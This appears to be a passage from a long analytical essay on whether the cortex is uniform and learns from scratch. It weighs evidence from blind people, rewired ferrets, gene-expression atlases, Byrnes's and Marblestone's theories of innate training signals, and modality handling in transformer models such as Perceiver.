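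Makin and Krakauer reply that activity does not establish function. A cortex deprived of its main input becomes more excitable, and weak signals that were always present may then show up in a scan. Disrupting the area would give better evidence. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made reading Braille, and in another, such pulses impaired their processing of word meanings. But the effects of repeated pulses spread beyond where they are applied. Makin and Krakauer also find it suspicious that pulses over visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did. These are fair doubts about the evidence for a new function, but they do not show that the visual cortex of blind people lacks one.

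Makin and Krakauer repeatedly use sighted adults to establish what a cortical area could do from the start, but sighted adults have had decades of vision. A more recent study by Mengyu Tian, Bedny and colleagues casts doubt on this baseline. They compared resting brain scans of 475 infants, 50 sighted adults and 30 blind adults, looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together. In sighted adults, visual cortex is more strongly coupled to the areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and reasoning. In blind adults the order is reversed. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of blind adults, while their primary visual cortex fell between the two adult groups.

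On this evidence, vision helps to produce the pattern found in sighted adults, and blindness partly preserves an earlier one. Bedny can argue that the infant's visual cortex is able to develop in more than one way, while Makin and Krakauer can argue that the connections a blind adult uses were present at birth. Coupling at rest shows which areas are connected but not what they compute, so it cannot show which description is right.

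### The ferrets against the criteria

The rewired ferrets are the hardest case for Makin and Krakauer, who accept that the animals' auditory thalamus received new input but caution that surgeons supplied it and that no natural form of plasticity would have brought retinal fibres there.

Makin and Krakauer also grant, at least provisionally, that the orientation map in A1 was new. Cells there had larger receptive fields than cells in V1 (each responded to a larger patch of the visual field) and responded more weakly, but they were about as selective for angle and for direction of movement. The connections of A1 changed too. Sharma and colleagues found that the long-range connections within A1 formed a pattern more like V1's. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that connections between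 the two hemispheres changed while those from thalamus to cortex did not. If reorganisation means a changed connectional fingerprint, this looks like a good example. Makin and Krakauer mention the connections within A1 but give them no weight in their verdict.

That verdict is based on a behavioural test in which the ferrets needed A1 in order to respond correctly to lights in the part of the visual field served by the rerouted pathway. But an animal can detect a light without distinguishing orientations, so the test is no evidence that the orientation map was useful. Makin and Krakauer infer that A1 was performing a generic operation, signal detection, on an unfamiliar input.

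Makin and Krakauer do not discuss the grating test, in which the ferrets also told coarse stripes from fine ones. This takes some spatial resolution, so "signal detection" understates what A1 was doing. But the ferrets could pass the test without registering which way the stripes ran, so the objection about orientation still holds. To answer it, an experimenter would have to train rewired ferrets to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones of the same width, and then remove A1.

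Researchers surgically rewired hamsters and tested them on telling light from dark, then on gratings, and then on rows of squares. They removed the auditory cortex of rewired hamsters that had learned the grating task and tested them again. They concluded that surgically created pathways can support the discrimination of visual patterns, which is much more than detecting light.

In explaining the ferret results, Makin and Krakauer make an important concession by endorsing a suggestion from Sur and his colleagues' original paper that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". A1 and V1 both receive signals from the thalamus in layer 4, amplify them through loops of excitatory cells, and sharpen them when active cells suppress their neighbours. On this reading, A1 could handle visual input because it was already much like V1.

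Much of the dispute about the ferrets, then, is about wording. A1 can develop either a map of pitch or a map of the retina, depending on what reaches it. Bedny might call this pluripotency, while Makin and Krakauer call it a pre-existing capacity. Makin and Krakauer insist that the disagreement is about more than terms, and their claim that the capacity extends only to areas built on a similar plan does have consequences. They ask whether retinal fibres would have produced the same result in the prefrontal cortex, but don't answer.

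Byrnes (2020) made a prediction of this kind in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, writing that if motor nerves came out of visual cortex, the tissue could control movement, though not quite as well as motor cortex does. He has since added a warning that the post contains mistakes. An experiment along either of these lines would tell us more about cortical uniformity than again rewiring one primary sensory area to serve a different sense.

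### Uniform or unformed

The concession helps to separate two questions that are easy to confuse when reasoning from the ferret experiments. The cortex is *uniform* if its areas run much the same algorithm. It is *unformed* if its areas have no useful function until they learn one, which is what Byrnes calls learning from scratch. A box of identical pocket calculators is uniform but not unformed, since each one works without learning anything. Byrnes's imagined cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would be unformed but not uniform.

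The ferret experiments are more direct evidence about whether cortex is uniform. If A1 can process visual input, its operations are probably not specific to sound. But A1 might have started with circuits useful for sound, which the visual input then reshaped, much as an engineer can retrain a network that already does another task.

In a 2014 commentary in *Science*, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean challenged the idea that the cortex is uniform. They suggested that it may contain many different elementary operations, combined in different ways from area to area. According to Byrnes, who considers this their most serious criticism, they listed ten computations they thought were fundamentally different. These include classifying what one sees at a glance, keeping something in working memory, making decisions, putting events in order, and variable binding, which links a placeholder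 to whatever currently fills it. For example, "subject of the sentence" may stand for "you" in one sentence and "the dog" in the next.

Byrnes tries to derive all ten from one algorithm. In his sketch, the cortex builds small models that predict when other models, or incoming signals, will be active, and it can combine compatible models. A model of "purple" and a model of "jar" make a model of a purple jar. For "You jump", the models for the two words predict a noun and a verb, and another model predicts a sentence in which a noun comes before a verb. He suggests that working memory results from active models fading slowly instead of switching off. He assigns part of decision making to the basal ganglia, which lie outside the cortex.

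These replies differ in quality. Byrnes admits that he had hardly looked into working memory and had not thought about variable binding in any depth, and nobody had built the algorithm to test whether it does all ten jobs. The list is not decisive either. It describes two of its entries, routing information and adjusting the strength of signals, as common to many cortical areas. More generally, the cortex needs different mechanisms for different jobs only if no single mechanism could learn them all, which is the point in dispute.

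In 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, challenged the idea that the brain starts out unformed. He argued that most animal behaviour is innate and that evolution produced most of what people credit to learning. Spiders, for example, hunt without being taught, and foals walk within hours of birth, which leaves them little time to learn.

He also asked how a genome could hold so much information. Recording where one connection goes in a brain of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A human brain with 10¹⁴ connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, hundreds of thousands of times what the genome can store. So the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain, a constraint he called the genomic bottleneck. Byrnes uses similar arithmetic to argue against a prewired cortex, but a short rule that grows a useful circuit would easily fit in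 the genome.

Byrnes objects that Zador discusses the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ greatly from the brainstem in how much it learns. This is a good response to the foal example, because a foal's first steps might not depend on its cortex. Byrnes's objection doesn't address the argument about compact rules, which could apply to the cortex as well.

| Author | Is the cortex uniform? | Does it start unformed? |
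|---|---|---|
| Cannell | Broadly yes | Yes, apart from a few simple circuits |
| Zhu | Probably | Probably |
| Byrnes | Yes, with regional wiring and settings | Yes |
| Bedny | Similar enough for areas to take on unrelated functions | Largely, though some connections are in place |
| Makin and Krakauer | Partly: primary sensory areas share operations | No |
| Marcus | No | The ten computations leave this open |
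| Zador | His argument does not depend on it | No, for the brain as a whole |

Makin and Krakauer therefore disagree with Byrnes more about what sensory areas can do before they learn than about whether those areas resemble each other.

### How areas acquire their identity

Genetic studies can show how much cortical areas differ and when the differences arise. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Xiaoyin Chen, Zador and colleagues measured the activity of 104 genes in 10.3 million cells from nine mouse hemispheres, including about 4.2 million cortical neurons. They used in situ sequencing, which reads gene activity in slices of tissue without removing the cells, so they knew each cell's location. They sorted the neurons into types and found that the mix of types in a piece of cortex predicted very well which area it came from. Groups of areas with similar mixes tended to match groups of heavily interconnected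 areas.

Chen and colleagues also removed both eyes from newborn mice, and the mix of cell types in the visual areas shifted towards the mixes in neighbouring areas of the same group. Signals from the eyes seem to sharpen the differences between related areas, while the broader grouping survives without them. The result fits neither the view that genes alone set each area's identity, since losing the eyes had an effect, nor the view that input sets everything, since the visual areas lost only their fine distinctions. The experiment removed one input without supplying another, so it did not test how retinal signals would affect the cell types of A1. The result is also compatible with the stem-cell alternative, on which input selects among programs already in the genes.

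Sur's laboratory found a similar mixture one stage earlier, in the thalamus. The visual and auditory parts of the thalamus express different genes, and the differences remain when the auditory part loses its normal input. Retinal fibres that grow into the auditory part arrange themselves using a chemical gradient already present there. Some of the order in rewired A1's map of the retina may therefore come from the auditory pathway that received the fibres, although people usually attribute the map to the new input.

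In humans, some cortical areas differ long before birth. Xuyu Qian and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, examined more than 18 million cells from eight areas of fetal cortex at seven stages of development. They used spatial transcriptomics, which, like in situ sequencing, records where in the tissue genes are active. Cell types changed gradually from front to back across most of the cortex, but there was a sharp boundary between V1 and the neighbouring secondary visual area as early as the twentieth week of pregnancy.

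A fetus at 20 weeks has seen nothing, so visual experience cannot have created that boundary. The study records when the boundary is present but not what produced it, so signals that do not depend on sight may have helped, including those from fibres growing in from the thalamus. A difference in cell types also does not mean that the fetal V1 can already do anything useful. A V1 with its own kinds of neuron might be able to process visual input without learning, or it might have to learn how, using neurons suited to visual data.

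### What would count against learning from scratch

Byrnes can accept almost all of this, including that areas differ before birth, because his definition of the learner includes innate wiring and regional settings. In the discussion below *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he gives convolutional networks as an example. Their design favours patterns among neighbouring pixels anywhere in the image, but an untrained network still recognises nothing.

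A reader in that discussion warned against being so accommodating, because built-in information can pass from an architecture or a learning rule into the weights very quickly. At the extreme, the first step of the "learning rule" might be to set every weight to its adult value, and a cortex with complete innate knowledge would then count as learning from scratch. Byrnes's definition excludes this extreme, because he says that a learning algorithm changes connections in a way that depends on the situation. It is less clear whether a rule counts as learning from scratch if it needs only a little activity, of a kind every healthy animal has, to produce much the same circuit every time.

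Vision may provide a real example. The reader pointed out that animals that have never seen anything, because their eyelids were sewn shut, still have cortical cells that respond most strongly to particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this would hold without retinal waves, which are bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina early in life. The cortex might learn from these waves as if they were sensory data. The reader replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex substantially. Mutant mice with less orderly waves have abnormal receptive fields and fail to follow moving gratings.

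That helps Byrnes's case, but it also narrows his disagreement with Makin and Krakauer. Genes build the retina that produces the waves, so evolution would supply the training input as well as the cortex that learns from it. The cortex would learn about edges from scratch, but that knowledge would still be innate in the ordinary sense, like the song of Byrnes's imaginary bird. An area's function could then be largely fixed by birth, as Makin and Krakauer maintain, because the area would already have learned from the waves.

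The same reader disputed Byrnes's argument from granule cells, which holds that evolution cannot prepare the circuits further along because wiring is random at the finest scale. Sensory cortex contains orderly maps, so neighbouring cells in layer 4 do similar things. A cell in the next layer would receive much the same signal whichever of them it connected to, and evolution could rely on that. The reader added that these connections are not random anyway, at least in the developing and mature brain. Byrnes can reply that learning made them orderly, but then he has to show that the wiring is random in newborn mammals before it can support his view.

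Byrnes says that if nobody could explain how the cortex might have learned one of its abilities, that would suggest the hypothesis is wrong. This test is weak, since an explanation may exist that nobody has thought of yet. A better test would look for useful output from the cortex that no earlier activity could have taught it.

Byrnes lists three things to check when looking to newborns for evidence of specialisation: whether the behaviour is real, whether the infant might have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out theirs. By three months an infant has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and it may learn some things in the womb. Byrnes cites a 2023 review in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that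 the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains control gradually over the first year and beyond. If silencing a newborn's cortex abolished a useful behaviour that the infant had had no chance to learn, that would be evidence against his view, though he allows for minor exceptions and one case might not be enough.

Makin and Krakauer cite a study of fish that developed working visual circuits without any neural activity during development. The result is striking, but fish have no neocortex and rely heavily on the midbrain for vision. Byrnes puts the midbrain in the steering subsystem, where he expects circuits to work without learning.

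Their evidence from children is harder for him to explain. Some children born with dense cataracts had them removed as late as age 12. They could see something at once and were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. If that illusion arises in the cortex, the cortex was interpreting visual scenes before it had any to learn from. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that the children may not have been completely blind, and that some remaining input may have helped their visual circuits develop. The result would count clearly against learning from scratch only if it held in animals that had received neither patterned light nor retinal waves, and disappeared when an experimenter silenced their visual cortex.

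## The case that training signals matter more than the learner

Adam Marblestone co-wrote the 2014 commentary that questioned whether the cortex is uniform. Two years later he helped propose how a fairly uniform cortex could do very different jobs. Evolution could keep the learning procedure much the same everywhere and vary what each area learns to do. On this view, much of an animal's innate knowledge lies in its training signals, so even if the cortex and a transformer turned out to be similar learners, comparing them would still leave out much of what distinguishes a human from a squirrel.

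Marblestone used to work on the neuroscience team at DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research, which sets up non-profit research organisations. He has held some version of this view for about ten years, though his emphasis has changed.

### From three hypotheses to one neglected ingredient

*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposes three hypotheses. The first is that the brain optimises cost functions (also called losses), meaning that the neurons in an area change to get better at whatever the cost function measures. The second is that these cost functions differ between areas and change as the animal develops. The third is that this optimisation happens within an architecture already suited to the animal's problems, with specialised structures such as the hippocampus for memory and the thalamus for directing the flow of information.

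Marblestone and colleagues begin their case for many cost functions by arguing that the world contains endless patterns, and the ones that matter to an animal may not stand out statistically. A young indigo bunting memorises the constellations before it leaves the nest, long before it needs them to migrate. They saw no reason why a generic algorithm, however powerful, would learn the things an animal needs in the order it needs them. They thought it might be much easier for evolution to build in a cost function that lets the animal learn a skill quickly than to build in the finished skill.

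Their most detailed example was a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, which learned to recognise hands without labelled pictures. The model began with a simple detector for "mover" events, in which one thing sets another in motion. Hands cause many such events, so the detector supplied likely examples of hands, and a second system used these to learn what hands look like. With a face detector added, the model could also learn to judge where someone was looking, on the assumption that people tend to look towards hands.

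The second system could outperform the crude detector that trained it because it used different cues, including the shape of the hand and its position on the body, and each cue could correct errors in the others. The model shows that a simple innate signal can start more sophisticated learning. In 2016, it was still an open question whether children learn about hands this way.

The paper also gave an evolutionary reason to keep the learning algorithm and the cost functions separate. If the whole cortex shares one algorithm, any improvement to it helps every area, while a change to one area's cost function can improve that area without disturbing the rest. This advantage is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the separation evolved, and the paper left open whether the brain has one.

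In a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone emphasized cost functions almost exclusively. He wrote that modern AI had "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules, but that training signals remained "deeply underexplored". In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called this a personal hunch. Engineers like losses that are simple to write down, such as next-word prediction. He suggested that evolution may have produced something closer to a long program, in which different brain areas have different losses that switch on at different ages.

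The argument now barely relies on the specialised architecture of 2016, and the claim of mastery is hard to reconcile with other things Marblestone told Patel. He said that nobody knows whether the cortex learns by anything like backpropagation, and that the brain's ability to keep learning throughout life might depend on its architecture or its learning rule. He also said he had not really worked on AI since language models took off. Engineers have found a learning rule that works very well, but the brain's rule could still be different and worth knowing.

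### How an innate signal could attach to a learned idea

The 2016 paper said little about which part of the brain supplies the cost functions. Marblestone now relies on Byrnes's answer, the steering subsystem. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes compares it to the part of a company's software that applies specific rules, such as which form to attach to a tax return from California. The brain's rules might include getting goosebumps when cold. When an animal is undernourished, another set of rules would make it feel hungry, lower its fertility and start rewarding its cortex for getting food. By the same reasoning, a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so two similar cortices would learn very different things. (Byrnes says this is oversimplified.)

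These rules need triggers. The bird detector in a mouse's brainstem, for example, responds to an expanding dark shape overhead. Byrnes argues that the genome could not use the visual cortex for this, because a cortex that learns from scratch might store the pattern in different cells in every mouse, or not store it at all. The steering subsystem therefore needs simple senses of its own, which for vision means the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that the surgeons destroyed in the ferrets. This argument depends on the cortex learning from scratch. If visual cortex has dependable functions at birth, as Makin and Krakauer believe, innate rules could connect to it directly.

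A further problem is that people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but innate senses are too simple to recognise an admired scientist. To explain Byrnes's solution, Marblestone gave Patel a simpler example, flinching from a spider.

When something small, dark and high in contrast moves quickly towards a person's body, the superior colliculus detects it, cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem trigger a flinch, and the steering subsystem sends a negative reward. The person learns to avoid that situation, and perhaps the actions that led to it, but nothing has yet connected the flinch to the idea of a spider.

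Meanwhile another group of cells, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch. These cells receive signals from many parts of the cortex, including cells that have come to represent spiders, kitchens and many other things. A moment later the person either flinches or does not, which shows whether the prediction was right. Connections from cortical cells that improved the prediction become stronger, and unhelpful ones weaken.

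The delta rule, a standard textbook learning rule, shows how this could work, though the brain's version would be more complicated. Let xᵢ be 1 when cortical cell *i* is active and 0 when it is not, and let wᵢ be the strength of its connection to the predictor. The prediction is p = Σ wᵢxᵢ. If y is 1 when a flinch follows and 0 when it does not, each connection changes by

Δwᵢ = η(y − p)xᵢ

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose η is 0.5 and all connections start at 0. A person sees a spider in the kitchen and flinches. The error is 1, so the "spider" and "kitchen" connections both rise to 0.5. On the next visit there is no spider and no flinch. The prediction of 0.5 was too high, and the "kitchen" connection falls to 0.25. After one more visit of each kind, "spider" stands at about 0.63 and "kitchen" at about 0.19. If the visits keep alternating, "spider" approaches 1 and "kitchen"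 approaches 0.

The cortical cells for "spider" also respond to the word, so when someone says "There's a spider on your back", the predictor becomes active even though the superior colliculus has detected nothing. Its output goes to the steering subsystem, which can then produce the same flinch and negative reward that a small dark shape triggers innately. The steering subsystem never had to represent spiders, because the predictor learned which cortical cells were active just before a flinch.

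The delta rule alone would gradually undo this learned fear, since most talk of spiders isn't followed by a spider. In Byrnes's fuller version, the steering subsystem sometimes uses the predictor's output as the correct answer, so the error is zero and the connections don't change. This protects the fear, but the brain then needs another innate rule for when to use the prediction and when to override it.

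Byrnes calls such a predictor a "thought assessor". He proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting one signal or action of the steering subsystem. One estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, while others predict goosebumps, tears or running from a predator. The thought assessors belong to the learning subsystem, and only the responses they learn to predict are innate. Marblestone likes that the genome has to specify only a few crude cues for each response, because learning extends the response to situations that no ancestor met. Those cues fit easily within Zador's genomic bottleneck.

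### The colliculus, the cell types and the songbird

Among other evidence for this picture, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes the superior colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that quickly detects motion, faces and threats. He says the brain can use it both to drive reflexes and to construct rewards. The mouse's escape circuit is an example of the reflexes, but it does not show that the colliculus also trains the cortex. An animal could have a fast innate system for emergencies and a separate cortex that learns without its help.

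Newborn babies are drawn to face-like patterns, such as two dark dots above a line. Byrnes thinks the brainstem forces their attention onto faces. A baby that looks at more faces gives its cortex more faces to learn from, so a general learner would get good at faces without a special cost function. Marblestone and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2016. The evidence therefore suggests that the steering subsystem influences what the cortex learns about. It doesn't show whether the subsystem changes the cortex's objective or only its data.

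Marblestone's second line of evidence is a survey of cell types. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in nearly 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They sorted the nuclei by gene activity into 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of which were neurons. They then located the cell types in brain slices from another mouse and counted how many types were needed to cover 95 per cent of the mapped material in each structure. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla in the brainstem.

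Marblestone reports this result correctly, and his reason for caring about it is sensible. Two neurons can connect without learning only if their genes give them molecules that let them recognise each other, so a region full of innate circuits should need many kinds of cell, whereas a region that learns can repeat a few kinds. He compares this repetition to the code for a transformer, which is hardly longer for eight layers than for three.

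The survey thus supports the claim that the steering subsystem contains a lot of innate wiring, but it provides much less evidence about training. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature, hormones and many reflexes, and would need varied cells even if they never sent the cortex a training signal. Langlieb and colleagues found only 13 clusters of neurons that use dopamine, the chemical most often linked to learning from reward, and 25 that use serotonin. Training signals may travel by other chemicals, as the 2016 paper predicted, but the atlas does not identify which cells carry them.

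The cortex also contains many kinds of cells. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* cites an earlier project that found about 100 distinct cell populations in the primary motor cortex alone. It is unclear how far the contrast holds in primates. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* describes great diversity in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but is based on samples from only small parts of both.

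Songbirds offer better evidence about training itself. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Marblestone, the bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. If so, the bird's brain computes its own training signal by comparing its performance with a memory, and changes that signal depending on the situation.

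Byrnes's theory would explain this with something like a thought assessor that measures how well the song matches. But the findings, as Marblestone describes them, would also fit a circuit that evolved only for song. Birds lack a six-layered cortex, and one well-studied skill cannot show that mammals have hundreds of such signals.

Fruit flies come closer to showing that one brain can contain many training signals. About 20 types of dopamine neuron connect to separate compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, and Marblestone and colleagues describe each type as training a different odour classifier. This is much like a set of thought assessors, each with its own training signal. Byrnes thinks the mushroom body and the cortex share an evolutionary origin, but the flies are better evidence for the part of the theory about predictors of reward and danger than for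 the claim that different areas of a mammal's cortex have different objectives.

### One learning rule and many objectives

In Marblestone and colleagues' view, cortical areas such as V1 and A1 may share a way of optimising but differ in both their data and their cost functions. They contrasted this with the idea that every cortical area runs the same algorithm with the same objective, such as reducing prediction errors, in which case V1 and A1 would differ only because they receive different data.

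A cortex of that kind is more like a set of networks that an engineer has trained separately, one to name photographs, another to transcribe speech and a third to play Go, than like one large model trained on a single loss. Zhu's argument doesn't explain where a cortex's objectives come from. If Marblestone is right, evolution produced them and stored them largely in the steering subsystem.

The likeness is imperfect, because cortical areas develop together and communicate constantly. The 2016 paper suggests they may even train each other. A child who sees a cup fall can predict a crash, and the sound that follows shows whether the prediction was right. To reproduce this, an engineer would have to train the networks at the same time, with some supplying part of the loss for others.

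The idea of many objectives fits sensory cortex least well. In an older post, *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes wrote that, as far as he could tell, the only training signal outside the frontal lobe is the error in predicting sensory input. If he is right, most of the cortex has one kind of objective, and the special training signals act on the frontal lobe and the thought assessors. Marblestone may hold a similar view, since he told Patel that the cortex might be a very general prediction engine.

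The results from rewired ferrets support the same conclusion. Their A1 developed its orientation map without a superior colliculus, so the map did not need a training signal from there. If A1 has a cost function designed for sound, it did not stop the area from organising itself around visual input. The simplest explanation is that early sensory areas learn by a general rule that works for both sound and vision. This is compatible with the hypothesis of Marblestone and colleagues, who note that simple local rules can produce orientation columns with no error signal from elsewhere. Their hypothesis is more relevant to areas further from the senses, such as those that specialise in faces, where nobody has done an equivalent experiment.

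### Whether anyone can test it

When two brain areas differ, it is hard to tell whether they have different cost functions. Marblestone and colleagues pointed out that different inputs, or some constraint unrelated to cost functions, could produce the same result. They suggested training artificial networks on several candidate cost functions and seeing which network's responses best match the real area's. They also suggested disturbing some connections and checking whether learning restores them, as it should if the area is optimising something. A more ambitious version would find the connections that carry error signals and stimulate them, so that the experimenter sets the objective.

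Thought assessors raise the same difficulty, and Marblestone admits much of it. He wrote in Asterisk that testing and refining Byrnes's proposals now would be "something of a fishing expedition", and told Patel that the theory is very speculative and that it is hard to name the exact next experiment. He wants maps of the connections in a whole mouse brain, in the human steering subsystem and in several mammals with different social instincts. He estimated that they would cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

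Patel objected that engineers can read every weight in an artificial network and still struggle to explain what it does. Marblestone replied that a map of the brain's wiring could be useful without explaining each learned circuit, because it could show how many kinds of training signal there are and where they go, and so rule out some accounts of how the cortex learns. His reply is reasonable, though the map would still not show what a signal trains the cortex to do.

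The theory is also worryingly hard to disprove, because whenever an animal learns something useful, someone can propose an innate signal that encouraged it to. To test the theory, researchers have to name the signal in advance. For example, they could silence a particular group of cells in the hypothalamus of young mice and predict which social skill the mice will fail to learn while their other learning stays normal. The hypothalamus research that Marblestone cites, on loneliness and mating in mice, concerns what motivates an animal and doesn't test whether a specific signal is needed to learn a specific skill.

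Language models learned language without rewards for eye contact or for pleasing a parent, and Marblestone conceded to Patel that such training signals are not strictly necessary. But the 2016 paper made a more modest claim, that innate cost functions reduce the amount of data an animal needs. Language models are not evidence against that claim, because they learn from far more words than any child hears.

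## How far today's networks are independent of modality

Today's networks are only partly independent of modality, though every version of the argument from networks to the cortex assumes that they are general. Attention works on any lists of numbers, whether they come from a photograph or a recording, but engineers have to convert each into lists and do so differently for each. They also decide what the loss measures, and they often give each modality its own components inside the network.

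### From a photograph and a sound to tokens

A common method is to cut a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, each of which becomes one token. Fourteen squares fit along each edge, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each square contains 256 pixels with three colour values each, and a learned table of weights turns those 768 numbers into the list that enters the shared trunk.

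Sound starts as a single series of pressure measurements, which engineers usually convert into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy each frequency band carries at each moment. At 100 frames a second, a recording of about ten seconds makes a grid of 128 bands by 1,024 frames. Dividing this grid into 16 × 16 squares, the same size as those used for the photograph, gives 8 × 64 = 512 tokens of 256 numbers each. The network can then process the sound exactly as it processes the photograph.

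The tokens depend on how engineers prepare the input. Squares of 32 by 32 would turn the photograph into 49 tokens and the sound into 128, which would reduce the computation needed but pack more detail into each token. *Meta-Transformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) lets neighbouring squares of a spectrogram overlap, and its formula would give about 1,200 tokens for the same ten seconds. Engineers also choose the frequency bands, often spacing them on the mel scale, which gives low pitches more bands because people tell low pitches apart more finely. The input is then already adapted to human hearing before the network is trained.

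Data augmentation, in which engineers alter the training examples to add variety, also brings in knowledge of the modality. With photographs, engineers crop them, flip them and shift their colours. A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the label stays correct, but a recording played backwards is no longer speech. Engineers have to know which changes preserve the meaning, and those changes differ between modalities.

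### Why position has to be added

Attention by itself ignores the order of its input. To see why, write X for the table that has one row per token, and P for any reordering of its rows. The queries, keys and values are Q = XW₁, K = XW₂ and V = XW₃, where the Ws are learned tables, so reordering the rows of X reorders the rows of all three in the same way. Then

Attention(PX) = softmax(PQ(PK)ᵀ/√d)PV = P softmax(QKᵀ/√d)PᵀPV = P Attention(X)

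Softmax, which turns matches into weights, works on each row separately, and the weight it gives a match does not depend on the match's position in the row. Reordering the matches therefore reorders the weights in the same way. The product PᵀP then cancels because Pᵀ undoes P.

Suppose someone shuffles the 196 squares of the photograph like the pieces of a jigsaw. Each square leaves the attention step with exactly the list it would have had in the intact picture. The small network that follows attention handles every token separately, so it does not restore the order either. If the network then averages its final lists to name the object, it will give the same answer for the picture and for the jumble. (A language model in which each token may draw only on earlier ones is an exception, since that restriction itself depends on the order.)

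Engineers attach a position encoding to every token. The encoding describes a word's place in the sentence, the row and column of a square of a photograph, or the time of a slice of sound. The attention formula can be the same for all three modalities partly because the position encodings, rather than the formula, carry each modality's layout.

### The Perceiver and the scrambled photographs

In *Perceiver*, Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) tried to remove as many of these choices as they could. Engineers cut photographs into square patches largely to save computation. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and comparing each one with every other takes about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer. The Perceiver first gathers information from the pixels into 512 lists of numbers, which takes about 26 million comparisons, and does most of its processing on those lists. It can therefore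 use single pixels as tokens, so nobody has to choose a patch size.

The network still needs information about position. Jaegle and colleagues gave it each pixel's two coordinates, along with sines and cosines of those coordinates at 64 frequencies. Of the 261 numbers describing each pixel, 258 encode its position and three encode its colour.

To test how much each kind of network depends on a built-in picture grid, the researchers rearranged the pixels in the same way in every image of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each pixel kept the encoding of its original position. They compared the Perceiver with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that first processes windows of 7 by 7 pixels, and ViT, a transformer that uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The scores are the percentage of images each network labelled correctly.

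| Network | Normal images | Scrambled images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 39.4 |
| ViT | 76.7 | 61.7 |
| Plain transformer on shrunken images | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Perceiver | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Perceiver with learned positions | 70.9 | 70.9 |

The algebra guarantees that the Perceiver scores the same on intact and scrambled images, so the informative result is the score of 78.0, which shows that a network without a built-in grid can match networks that have one. ResNet-50 lost 34 points on scrambled images because neighbouring pixels no longer came from neighbouring parts of the scene. Both ResNet-50 and ViT still scored far above chance by using the position encodings.

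The main version of the Perceiver received the layout of the picture through its position encodings. The encodings of the version in the last row began as random numbers, so it had to learn from the photographs which pixels lay close together, and it still labelled 70.9 per cent of images correctly. This result is better evidence for a general architecture than the main version's unchanged 78.0 per cent. The gap of seven points may have more than one cause, because the version with learned encodings attended to the image once instead of eight times, as training with eight was unstable.

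The same architecture also did well on sound. On a large test of recognising events such as music or barking, the Perceiver scored 38.3 when it received short stretches of raw audio and 38.4 when it received a mel spectrogram, so the spectrogram's frequency scale, which is based on human hearing, made practically no difference. When training the network on sound and video together, the researchers removed the video from a random 30 per cent of examples, apparently to stop the network relying on it too heavily. Without this step, the combined score fell by more than three points.

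Jaegle and colleagues wrote that they "still employ modality-specific augmentation and position encoding", and left fully modality-agnostic learning to future research. They trained a separate Perceiver for each kind of data, so the networks shared an architecture and a learning rule but not weights. They also adjusted the settings for each kind, using eight passes over an image and two over a recording.

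Zhang and colleagues also shared the weights. Their Meta-Transformer sends 12 kinds of data, from text to X-rays, through one trunk that they had trained on images and then frozen. Each kind of data has its own tokenizer and output stage, and some of the tokenizers have a good deal of knowledge built in. The tokenizer for three-dimensional scans, for instance, groups every sampled point with its nearest neighbours, so the trunk receives tokens that already describe local shape.

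### One trunk for pictures and sound

Many systems that handle both pictures and sound use two separately trained networks and combine their outputs only inside a language model. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two networks with a single encoder. The system converts documents, images, audio recordings and videos into structured text that records their contents and where or when each element occurs.

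The system applies one learned table to each 16-by-16-pixel square of an image. It converts sound to a mel spectrogram, which three small convolutional layers reduce to 13 tokens per second, about a quarter as many as in the example above. These two input stages, or stems, contain less than 3 per cent of the encoder's parameters. Both kinds of token then pass through the same 28 layers, which have about 0.4 billion parameters. Separate output stages merge neighbouring tokens and adapt them for a language model with 4.5 billion parameters, which generates the result. Written text skips the 28 shared layers and goes directly to the language model.

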